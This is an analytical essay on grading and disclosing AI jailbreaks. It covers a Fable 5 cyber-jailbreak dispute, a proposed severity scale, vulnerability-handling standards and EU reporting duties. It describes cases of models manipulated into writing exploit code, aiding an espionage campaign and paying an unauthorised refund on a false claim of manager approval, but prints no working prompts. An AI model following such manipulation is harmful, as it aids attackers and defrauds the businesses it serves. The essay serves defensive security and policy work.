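Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Anthropic gave it to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work. The public got Claude Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block requests and answers that look like dangerous hacking.

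Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, the Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using either model on 12 June, as ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

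The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The news site The Decoder reports that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during everyday coding. Resilient Cyber's author set off Fable's safeguards just by asking it for recent research on jailbreaks.

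Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post doesn't say so.

### What the parties disagreed about

On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the technique a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It added that other public models could find the same minor flaws without any bypass. It also argued that if recalling a product over such a finding became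 the general standard, nearly all new releases by the leading AI companies would stop.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) while the two sides were still negotiating. It reports that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken the model, and that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. The administration called the source of the jailbreak report a "highly credible trusted partner". The source's credibility is a reason to believe that the bypass worked, which Anthropic later accepted, but it is little evidence of how dangerous the bypass was.

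Anthropic tested how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities by giving the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. At least eight models could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. This is the best published evidence on the dispute, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. But Anthropic doesn't describe how much help it gave the weaker models, which matters because finding a flaw in a large program is much harder than recognising one in a file that someone has already picked out.

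The comparison also covers only what the technique had produced so far, and officials may have worried more about what it could produce next. A prompt that gets a model to find simple flaws might also get it to find difficult ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. That would answer the concern if Anthropic's tests included harder targets, but it doesn't say whether they did.

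Anthropic also argued that the bypassed refusal fell within Fable's safety margin, the probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A minor jailbreak bypasses only refusals in this margin, a narrow harmful one releases a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one releases a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic classed Amazon's technique as minor and said it involved only routine defensive work.

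That seems fair for most of what Amazon found. Programmers look for flaws in their own code every day, and Anthropic would rather allow it. It seems less fair for the exploit code. A single demonstration exploit, which a small model can also write, is hardly alarming. But the list of uses that Anthropic published after the redeployment puts exploit development outside the margin, among the high-risk activities that Fable should refuse until the company can limit access to people it has checked.

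The episode is a problem for the view that every defeated safeguard is a vulnerability. On that view, Amazon found a vulnerability even though the safeguard mostly blocked requests its owner would have preferred to answer.

Evidence about Fable's safeguards in general is mixed. Anthropic's model card, cited by CNAS, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true, since a technique may work in long tasks without working across many kinds of attack. In July the safety non-profit FAR.AI measured the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol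 withstood the attempts, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

### How the scale works

Anthropic outlined its proposed scale on 30 June and published a fuller draft within days. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale addresses a lasting problem. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

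The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor starts by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have | 0: no further than existing tools | 4: output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if misused |
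| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | 0: a single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0: months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

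Capability gain, the first axis, depends on how useful the output is to someone who knows about hacking. Ease of weaponization, the third, depends on how skilled the attacker has to be at prompting language models. A jailbreak might rate high on either axis and low on the other, for example if anyone can use it but its output is of no use to a professional intruder.

Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a model reports fifty flaws and only three are real, the attacker needs an expert to find the three, and the jailbreak was supposed to replace that expert.

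The calculation itself is short. Call the four scores G, B, W and D, in the order of the table.

1. If G = 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.
2. Otherwise, the assessor adds G + B + W + D and converts the total into a provisional level.
3. The assessor may raise that level but may not lower it.

Anthropic suggests three reasons for raising a jailbreak's level. The jailbreak may have produced something dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. It may combine with other unresolved findings into something materially worse. Or there may be no way to mitigate it soon. Google and OpenAI, by contrast, cite the lack of a discrete fix as a reason to leave jailbreaks out of a bounty.

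Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples from the ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while getting a model to produce an SQL injection like those in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

Because scoring stops if the capability gain is zero, the first axis affects the result more than simple addition would suggest. Amazon's technique, as Anthropic described it, was little more than a request to read some code and fix it. That takes almost no skill, and anyone could read the description on Anthropic's website. If Fable gave the attacker nothing new, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of how easy or public it was. If Fable gave even a slight advantage, the ease and publicity would add to the total, and the level could jump. Anthropic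 and the government disagreed about capability gain, and even a small disagreement about that can become a large one about severity.

Because the scale adds its scores together, a jailbreak that helps attackers slightly but is broad, easy and public can also reach the same total as one that helps experts a great deal but is narrow, laborious and secret. Most people would probably worry more about the second if a hostile government had it. An assessor can use judgement to raise the second jailbreak's level but not to lower the first one's, so the scale is more likely to overrate nuisances than to underrate serious dangers. That is a sensible way for a safety measure to err, but it may lead engineers to fix the less serious jailbreak first.

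### The espionage campaign on this scale

Speeding up experts counts as a gain on Anthropic's first axis, so the labour Claude saved the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign counts too. On an all-or-nothing view of capability, Claude would have added nothing if the group could have managed the same intrusions with more people.

Claude invented login details, so the operators had to check its work, which would lower the score. Breadth would raise it, because Claude helped at nearly every stage of the intrusions. Misrepresenting one's purpose takes no rare skill with language models, although the operators also built a system for running many tasks at once. The campaign would therefore rank well above CJS-0, but how far above depends largely on how much checking the operators had to do, which outsiders cannot measure.

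The CJS scale also easily separates the campaign from a tasteless joke, which the test of authority cannot do. The scale doesn't determine whether either is a vulnerability in the vendor's product, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to keep logs. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, exposed a great many servers. It let an attacker run code on a server by getting the server to log a specially written line of text.

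Anthropic imagines three versions of a case in which a jailbroken model finds this flaw. Two are set in December 2021, and no other tool or model can find the flaw. The jailbreak is severe because it shows the attacker a way into servers worldwide that hardly anyone knows to defend against. In the third version, a present-day model finds the same flaw, which every scanner now detects and the public record describes in detail. The capability gain is therefore zero, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

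The model does the same thing in all three versions, and only the surrounding tools have changed. Similarly, the verdict on the refund agent under the impact criterion changed when the shop added a date check, although the model was just as easy to persuade. The shop had to build that check, but a jailbreak's CJS level can fall without any work by the model's vendor, because other companies release better models.

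A CJS level therefore means little without a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level presumably limits only the assessor's discretion at the time of scoring, since otherwise the level could never fall as the baseline changed. A vendor that scored the same jailbreak in June and again in December could correctly report two different levels.

The baseline also depends on how careful other vendors are. Anthropic counts weaker AI models among the existing tools, but it is unclear whether that includes a rival model the attacker has to jailbreak first. FAR.AI needed less than $300 to break Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. If those models count, a Fable jailbreak that unlocked only what they can do would save an attacker a few hundred dollars. That may be an accurate measure of what the jailbreak adds, but it also means that one company's poor safeguards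 lower the measured severity of every other company's failures, and each company can point to the others when its own model helps with an attack.

### How it differs from CVSS

Anthropic cites CVSS as a model, and both systems turn several judgements into one rating. They measure different things, though.

| | CVSS | CJS |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Harm to the flawed system and to systems connected with it | Help to an attacker, who may use it against any system |
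| Baseline | None; a complete loss of confidentiality counts the same whatever else attackers can do | Tools available on the date of scoring |
| Effort | Access, privileges and user interaction that the attack needs | Skill with language models and number of attempts |
| Public knowledge of the technique | Left out of the base score | Raises the total |
| Result | 0 to 10 | Five levels |

Comment and Control shows that the two ratings can differ widely. Anthropic gave the flaw in its own tool a CVSS score of 9.4 because it let a stranger read a project's keys. The attack would probably be only CJS-0, if that scale covers it at all, because the attacker wrote the command that Claude ran, and gained access but no expertise.

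By contrast, a jailbreak that gets Fable to write a new exploit in a chat window would give a CVSS assessor looking at Fable no impact to score, because Anthropic's servers lose no data and no customer's account changes. The exploit might still deserve CJS-4. If it attacked a flaw in someone else's product, that flaw would get its own CVSS score, but the record would not include the model's part in finding it.

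The CJS scale thus measures the impact of bypasses that ordinary bounties exclude. Microsoft and Google already use a cruder version of its first axis, since both have rules that depend on what an attacker could do without the model. Bounties for universal biology jailbreaks rest on similar reasoning about what a novice could gain. Anthropic's draft adds degrees of impact, so reports can be graded rather than only ruled in or out of scope.

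However, the draft covers only hacking. It doesn't cover biology, and Anthropic either leaves fraud without malware, general financial crime and game cheating to other safeguards or doesn't treat them as harmful. The refund agent in version (b) would get no meaningful level, because tricking a shop out of $180 requires no hacking.

### Tools and privileges

None of the four axes covers what an agent is allowed to do, which is Resilient Cyber's main criticism. The same jailbreak could work on a customer service chatbot and on an agent that controls a company's live systems, with very different consequences for the company. Resilient Cyber wants later versions to account for the systems an agent can reach, the data it can read, the actions it can take unsupervised, and the effects a jailbreak would have in a particular deployment.

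Ease of weaponization covers a small part of this. Anthropic gives a higher score when the model does more of the work, and an agent that runs its own exploits does more than a chat model that prints them. But the score doesn't depend on the agent's permissions. If the technique took equal effort, an agent with the master password to a payment system would get the same score as an agent with no passwords.

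The omission is reasonable because Anthropic knows what Fable can do but not what each customer has connected it to, and a single rating for the technique has to serve all of them. CVSS has the same limitation, so it lets organisations adjust the base score to their own circumstances. Resilient Cyber expects a similar adjustment for jailbreaks but doubts that it will work, because most organisations never adjusted their CVSS scores.

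Resilient Cyber reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped setting federal repair deadlines by CVSS score. It now uses a decision process called SSVC, whose criteria include whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. Another system, EPSS, uses data to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw within 30 days. Anthropic's last two axes also concern the likelihood of exploitation, but they are guesses made by people. For a model that runs on Anthropic's servers, the best data would come from the company's own logs, and Anthropic now keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks.

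CNAS comes closer to covering agents, proposing four axes of its own: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks corresponds roughly to capability gain, universality to breadth, and diffusion to how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. Depth, which has no equivalent in Anthropic's draft, records whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation or through a long task that an agent carries out by itself. Agents often do their damage over many steps, so a technique that fails after the first answer is much less useful for an intrusion. Depth measures how long the model keeps cooperating, but it leaves out permissions, which determine what the model can reach during that time.

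0DIN, the bounty program for AI flaws, had a different scale, which it explains in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*. It calculates a score from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors that the technique affects, and BM is the share of tested models. RT measures how easily the technique transfers to other subjects, and FD measures the quality of the forbidden output. All four run from 0 to 1. A jailbreak that works on one of five vendors and one of ten models, with RT and FD both at 1, scores 6.65. One that works on every vendor and model, but has only 0.5 for both RT and FD, scores 7.0.

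The two scales can rate the same jailbreak very differently. 0DIN treats a technique as more serious the more companies' models it defeats, whereas on Anthropic's scale the gain falls to zero if many models can already produce the same output. 0DIN's approach suits the jailbreaks that CERT/CC published in April 2025, which worked on up to eight services. It would underrate a jailbreak of a model that can do something no other model can, which was the danger the government feared in June.

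### Who should assign the level?

Anthropic reviews reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 submitted through a program on HackerOne. It mentioned no rewards when it announced the program. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, it promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. Leaks of the system prompt don't qualify, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

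Several critics are troubled that the company that sells the model also confirms the severity of a jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, describes reporting jailbreaks to developers with whom the organisation already has close contacts. The developers listened, but they disputed the severity, set their own timetables for repairs and gave no guarantee of acting. Under a common scale, a developer that wanted to minimise a finding would at least have to name the tool that already does the same thing, rather than just call the finding minor.

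Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors maintaining the system that scores their own flaws. Anthropic also drafted the scale right after a costly recall, and the jailbreak in that incident, as Anthropic describes it, would rate the lowest level. Capability gain can still be a good measure, but someone other than Anthropic should be able to check the score. Resilient Cyber would like the work to move to a body such as OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws called AIVSS, starting with agents. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project, as are people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and NIST.

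Discoverability creates a further conflict of interest. A technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so a researcher can raise the severity of their own finding by publishing it, and a vendor can keep the score down with a non-disclosure agreement. The scores would be accurate in both cases, because publication helps attackers. But a low severity level might reflect the vendor's control over the researcher as much as the quality of its safeguards.

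CNAS wants two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, to run a permanent process for receiving jailbreak reports, reproducing each attack and its variants, testing them on models from across the industry and judging their severity. The response would depend on the result and could range from a patch to identity checks to withdrawing the model. The agencies would also meet the developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

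Industry-wide testing is the most valuable part of this proposal. If CAISI had given Amazon's tasks to weaker models before 12 June, both sides would have argued from the same results. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to hand over its new safeguards for testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House also completed a voluntary framework in August for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models. Such tests could help establish the baseline for capability gain, though measuring a model's abilities is different from measuring what a particular jailbreak releases.

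CNAS would also have the agencies authorise public disclosure, which is harder to accept. Researchers who now need a vendor's permission to publish would need the government's, and officials who had ordered a recall would decide when outsiders could see the evidence for it. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes legal protection for researchers who act in good faith and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass standard reports to every affected company. The centre would spread information more widely, but it could not order a vendor to withdraw a model, which may be necessary in the cases CNAS's proposal is meant for.

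The idea of a common scale has since spread beyond Anthropic's partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. Resilient Cyber thought the worst outcome would be each company inventing its own system. A shared system would reduce that risk, but it would still belong to the companies whose models it rates.

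## What full vulnerability handling would require of vendors

A vendor that accepts a bypass as a vulnerability takes on a series of tasks, from answering the person who reported it to telling customers what to do. Two international standards set out most of them. ISO/IEC 29147 covers dealings with outsiders, mainly receiving reports and publishing advisories, while ISO/IEC 30111 covers the investigation and repair in between. The CVE Program's rules cover assigning ID numbers to vulnerabilities. The process is easiest for software that has version numbers and always responds the same way to the same input.

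The refund agent in version (b) has neither property. A customer falsely claims that a manager approved an exception, the agent refunds $180 on an expired order, and the server doesn't check the date. Suppose the shop rents this agent from a software company that also supplies several hundred other shops and uses a third company's model. A shopper who works in security finds the problem and reports it.

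### From the first report to a severity score

The shopper may not know where to send the report, because the shop lost the money, the software company wrote the refund function, and the lie worked on the third company's model. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems and found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Most lack fields for details that developers need, such as the model's version and whether the person reached it through a website or another company's product.

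The software company could accept reports about the whole agent and pass on anything that concerns the model. Its reporting form should ask for the time of the conversation and its identifier, if the shopper can see one. Staff can then look up the exchange, including the tool call that issued the refund.

Next, an engineer has to reproduce the attack. If the lie succeeds in one conversation out of ten, five tries will all fail 59% of the time, and the engineer may close a valid report. A 95% chance of seeing the attack succeed takes 29 tries. The model may also have changed since the shopper wrote in, in which case failing to reproduce the attack today is weak evidence that it didn't work last week.

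A vendor can prepare to reproduce a reported jailbreak by keeping dated copies of everything that shapes the agent's behaviour, including the system prompt, filters and tool settings, and by asking the model's developer to keep old models available. It can then replay the reported conversation a hundred times in a test shop and use software to count the refunds. This lets it tell whether a report is genuine without a cut-off like OpenAI's 50% rule. Reports about agents can also be easier to check than reports about chatbots, because the shop's payment records show whether a refund went out on day 45, even if the model responds differently when asked again.

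By the following week the company may have fifty reports. In one, the shopper claimed to be the manager. In another, the shopper invented a sick relative, and in a third, the shopper made the request in verse. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that nearly identical reports could flood a reporting system, and suggested grouping reports by similar meaning instead of exact wording. That would help with paraphrases, but it would separate the manager story from the sick relative story, although both get the same refund. It might also merge two reports that use the manager story, one to get a refund and the other to get a stranger's address.

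Grouping reports by the action and the missing control works better. All fifty shoppers got a late refund because the server never checked the date, so adding that check would resolve every report. The CVE rules have a similar effect because they call for a single number when it's unclear whether two problems can be fixed separately. Salomon and colleagues want companies to combine reports according to the agent's standing powers, since one excessive power can cause a different event each time.

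Severity is hard to settle. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, an attack that requires only an ordinary customer account and causes a limited loss of integrity scores 4.3. An assessor could argue that the attack is highly complex because its success depends partly on luck, which would lower the score to 3.1. CVSS has no metric for success rate. Anthropic's jailbreak scale accounts for how many tries an attack needs, but it covers only hacking.

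The company could publish the measured rate next to the score, for example "30 of 300 conversations". But it should be slow to lower the score because of that rate, since the shopper can try again in only a few minutes.

### Numbering a product without versions

The CVE rules don't require a fix and provide a tag for hosted services, so the refund flaw could be given a CVE number. The vendors in Comment and Control issued none. The record would name the software company's agent and describe the missing date check. Listing the affected versions would be difficult, because shops rent whatever version the company is running that day.

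Dates can replace version numbers for the refund function, since the company knows when it launched the function and when it added the check. Dates work less well for the model, because its developer may update it without notice or serve different versions to different customers, and a later update could undo an earlier improvement. The software company could insist on fixed, named model versions and record which one each shop's agent used. If a shop had written the agent for itself, a public vulnerability number would be of little use, because nobody else would be running that agent.

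### When is a bypass fixed?

The model's developer can make the lie less likely to work by training the model on similar conversations. Suppose that this cuts the success rate from 10% to 1% per try. If each try is independent of the others, the chance that 300 tries all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The table gives the number of tries an attacker needs at other rates.

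| Success rate per try | Tries for an even chance of success | Tries for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

A tenfold improvement in the model makes the attacker do about ten times as much work. This helps much more against a shopper who types each message by hand than against someone who scripts the conversations.

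The same arithmetic limits what the vendor can learn by testing. Suppose engineers run the attack 300 times after the retraining and it never works. If the attack's true success rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the engineers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of failed attempts gives roughly the same limit. Twenty failed attempts with no successes are compatible with a rate of nearly 14%, though they might look convincing in a bug report.

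Because both calculations use the same equation, after 300 clean tests the engineers can't exclude a per-attempt success rate that would give an attacker with 300 tries a 95% chance of succeeding. They have to run many more tests than the number of tries an attacker is likely to make. About 3,000 clean tests would lower the upper limit on the per-attempt rate to 0.1%, but at that rate an attacker with 300 tries would still have a 26% chance.

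Real attempts aren't fully independent. A model may respond to identical wording in nearly the same way each time, so someone who only repeats a failed message could succeed less often than the table suggests, and someone who learns from each refusal could succeed more often. The confidence limit also applies only to the kinds of conversation that the engineers tested, and a new story about a manager may have a different success rate.

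A control on the server avoids most of this. The software company can make the refund function reject refunds for orders more than 30 days old unless the shop's own records contain a manager's approval. The lie then fails even if the model acts on it. An engineer can test the function on day 30 and day 31, with and without an approval, and will get the same results until somebody changes the code or the settings. The check can still have bugs. For example, if the agent can write approvals into the shop's records, the shopper only has to get it to write one first.

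Some shops may want their agents to use discretion about late refunds. They could cap these refunds at $400 a day in total, which limits the loss whether the lie works 1% of the time or always. They could also send an order to a member of staff after the agent has refused three requests about it. At a 1% success rate, three tries give the shopper about a 3% chance. The three-request limit has to apply to each order rather than each account, because a shopper can open a new account but can't easily get a second expired order.

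The company would then record the date check as a fix and the retraining as a mitigation. For the remaining risk, it could use a procedure that Salomon and colleagues recommend for excessive agent powers, in which a named person accepts the risk for a limited period and sets a date to review it. If the model changes, the review should happen sooner, because the old test results come from a model that the shops no longer use.

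### What to tell the shops, and when

In an advisory, the vendor would tell the shops which dates were affected and that the agent could pay refunds outside their rules. The vendor should also ask them to search for refunds on expired orders, because the date check doesn't recover money already paid out.

The software company can easily reach the shops because it bills each of them. The model's developer has a harder job because it may not know which of its business customers have connected the model to payments. It would have to warn all of them or rely on companies like the software company to pass the warning on.

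The software company can add the date check to every shop's agent on the same day and publish the advisory soon afterwards, or allow a few weeks if shops first have to connect their approval records. It shouldn't wait for the model to be fixed, because people may always be able to talk the model into a refund. If the report concerned only the model, the company could set a fixed deadline, as Anthropic does for ordinary software flaws, and publish the jailbreak's measured success rates without its wording.

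### The European Union's reporting duty

The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes part of this process compulsory for some products sold there. Since 11 September 2026, their manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. Most of the Act's other obligations start on 11 December 2027.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition doesn't require a coding error, and "susceptibility" fairly describes a model that people can persuade to break its rules. A vulnerability counts as "actively exploited" once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it against a system without the owner's permission. The Act's preamble refers to a security breach affecting the manufacturer's users or anyone else.

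A shopper who lies to get $180 seems to fit the definition, since the shop never permitted it. A manufacturer might argue, though, that a wrongly paid refund is fraud, not a security breach. The shopper who reported the problem would not trigger the reporting duty, because the preamble exempts discoveries made through good-faith testing. Guan's demonstrations in Comment and Control would have been exempt too. Manufacturers may still report such findings voluntarily.

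The 2025 espionage campaign, which took place before the duty began, would have been harder to classify. It caused breaches at outside organisations, which the preamble covers. But the attackers got past Claude's refusals in their own sessions, and the definition applies only if they exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. Someone would have to decide whether "system" meant the attackers' computers, Anthropic's servers or the victims' networks.

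A manufacturer has three deadlines for an actively exploited vulnerability.

| Deadline | What the manufacturer sends |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | An early warning, including the EU countries where it knows the product is available |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | General information about the product, the vulnerability and the exploit, with any measures that it has taken or that users can take |
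| 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | A final report on the severity, the impact, the remedy and anything known about the attacker |

The reports go through a single online platform to a national computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. If the manufacturer doesn't inform them in time, the response team may.

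The wording of the last deadline suits AI products fairly well because a "mitigating" measure is enough to start the 14 days. A manufacturer can therefore report that it has reduced a bypass's success rate to 1% without claiming to have removed the bypass.

The first deadline depends on when a manufacturer becomes "aware". According to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission's test is whether an initial assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says a customer's complaint or a news story can start the countdown. For an agent, a conversation log and a matching payment may provide enough certainty before an engineer reproduces the attack. The guide also says the platform doesn't yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so companies need to keep their own evidence.

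### Which agents the Act covers

The refund agent probably falls outside the Act, because the shops rent it as an online service. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, software is covered if users receive it and can operate it on their side, while software that runs remotely is usually out of scope. However, the Act covers remote processing if the manufacturer is responsible for developing it and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, advises companies to assess whether each remote component is part of the product.

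| How people get the agent | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| It runs on the vendor's servers and people use it through a website | Outside, though a separate EU directive on network security (NIS2) may apply |
| It comes in an app that depends on the vendor's own servers | Inside, including the service on those servers |
| It is a downloaded coding agent that uses the same company's hosted model | Inside, probably including the hosted model |
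| It comes in an app that uses another company's hosted model | The app is inside; the other company's service is probably outside |

The same lie could therefore cause a reportable loss through a shop's app but not through its website. That boundary makes sense for a law about products, but it matches neither the impact criterion nor the mechanism criterion.

Jones Day (2026) notes that the duty covers in-scope products already on the market before December 2027, and Addleshaw Goddard adds that it continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. From December 2027, manufacturers must also test their products regularly. Orrick says they can't just repeat the same tests and must review whether new threats call for different ones. A company that only reran last year's jailbreaks would have trouble meeting that standard.

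The EU's legal database marks the Act as changed since its adoption, but the deadlines on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page still match the original text. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) mentions one addition, a regulation on when a national response team may delay passing a report to other countries. In its non-binding guidance of 27 July 2026, the Commission notes that the Act may overlap with the EU's AI Act, and it has said that later guidance may deal with this.

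An article in the Cyber Resilience Act lets high-risk AI systems satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act. This could save manufacturers some duplicate paperwork, but it doesn't settle whether a refusal bypass is a vulnerability.

### A wider category with its own reporting route

Some researchers prefer to collect reports of every kind of AI problem and classify them afterwards. Longpre and Appel's 2025 proposal was an early version of this idea, and included legal protection for researchers and a shared disclosure centre. FLARE-AI turns part of it into a working reporting form.

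Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" for conditions or behaviours that let someone violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. This is close to CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, except that the policy doesn't have to concern security. With this definition, nobody would have to decide whether a refusal rule was a security policy before reporting a jailbreak.

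To design the form, they studied the 12 existing systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted detail. The existing forms ranged from 7 fields (OpenAI's bug bounty form) to 53 (a form run by MITRE, a US research organisation). FLARE-AI requires 6 fields and offers up to 30.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions follow. If the shop had lost money, the refund shopper would answer yes to both and then get questions about the attacker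 as well as the damage.

At the end of the form, the shopper can download the report or send it to several recipients at once, including AI developers, CERT/CC and public databases of AI incidents. The form suggests recipients based on the systems named in the report. It produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and by default it doesn't store a copy on its server.

This would help most with a flaw that affects several companies. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same attack might work on both companies' systems. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier case in which researchers told several commercial providers about an attack that used invisible characters in text. The researchers got little response, and most of the providers didn't fix the problem at the time.

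The evidence that FLARE-AI works is still slight. Security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found, and complained about ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option. The designers fixed these problems but haven't measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also describe a trial of a related approach at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference, where participants submitted statistically valid reports and an independent panel settled disputes. The trial showed that people can organise such a process for an event, which is easier than running it all year.

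FLARE-AI also leaves the argument about vulnerabilities mostly unresolved. It defines both a vulnerability and a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and the two terms differ mainly in which profession uses them. The software company would receive a well-organised report but still have to decide whether to request a CVE number. The form does not prepare reports for regulators, so a manufacturer covered by the Cyber Resilience Act would have to file separately.

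### What wider reporting would cost

Vendors already struggle to read all the reports they receive. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions to the platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and most were false alarms or poor-quality AI-generated findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, suspended their paid bounty in January, and the software company Nextcloud paused its own in April.

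These figures cover ordinary software flaws, and jailbreaks could add to the workload. A language model can reword one working prompt endlessly, and if a form sent each report to ten organisations, fifty rewordings would become 500 items to sort. Reports also take longer to check when the attack works only some of the time. At a 10% success rate, checking a thousand reports would take about 29,000 test conversations, or 29 per report.

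Automation can handle much of that, since a machine can hold the conversations. *Computing* reports that the bounty platform HackerOne has introduced AI agents to validate findings, and that its chief executive has seen more high-quality reports produced with AI's help.

Vendors can screen reports of agent jailbreaks more simply. The software company could give researchers a test shop and ask for the number of a refund that should not have gone through. It could then reject a false report in seconds, without anyone reading the conversation. A content jailbreak produces no such number, so a person or program has to judge whether the text is dangerous. The need for that judgment is a better argument for handling content jailbreaks separately than the lack of a complete fix is.

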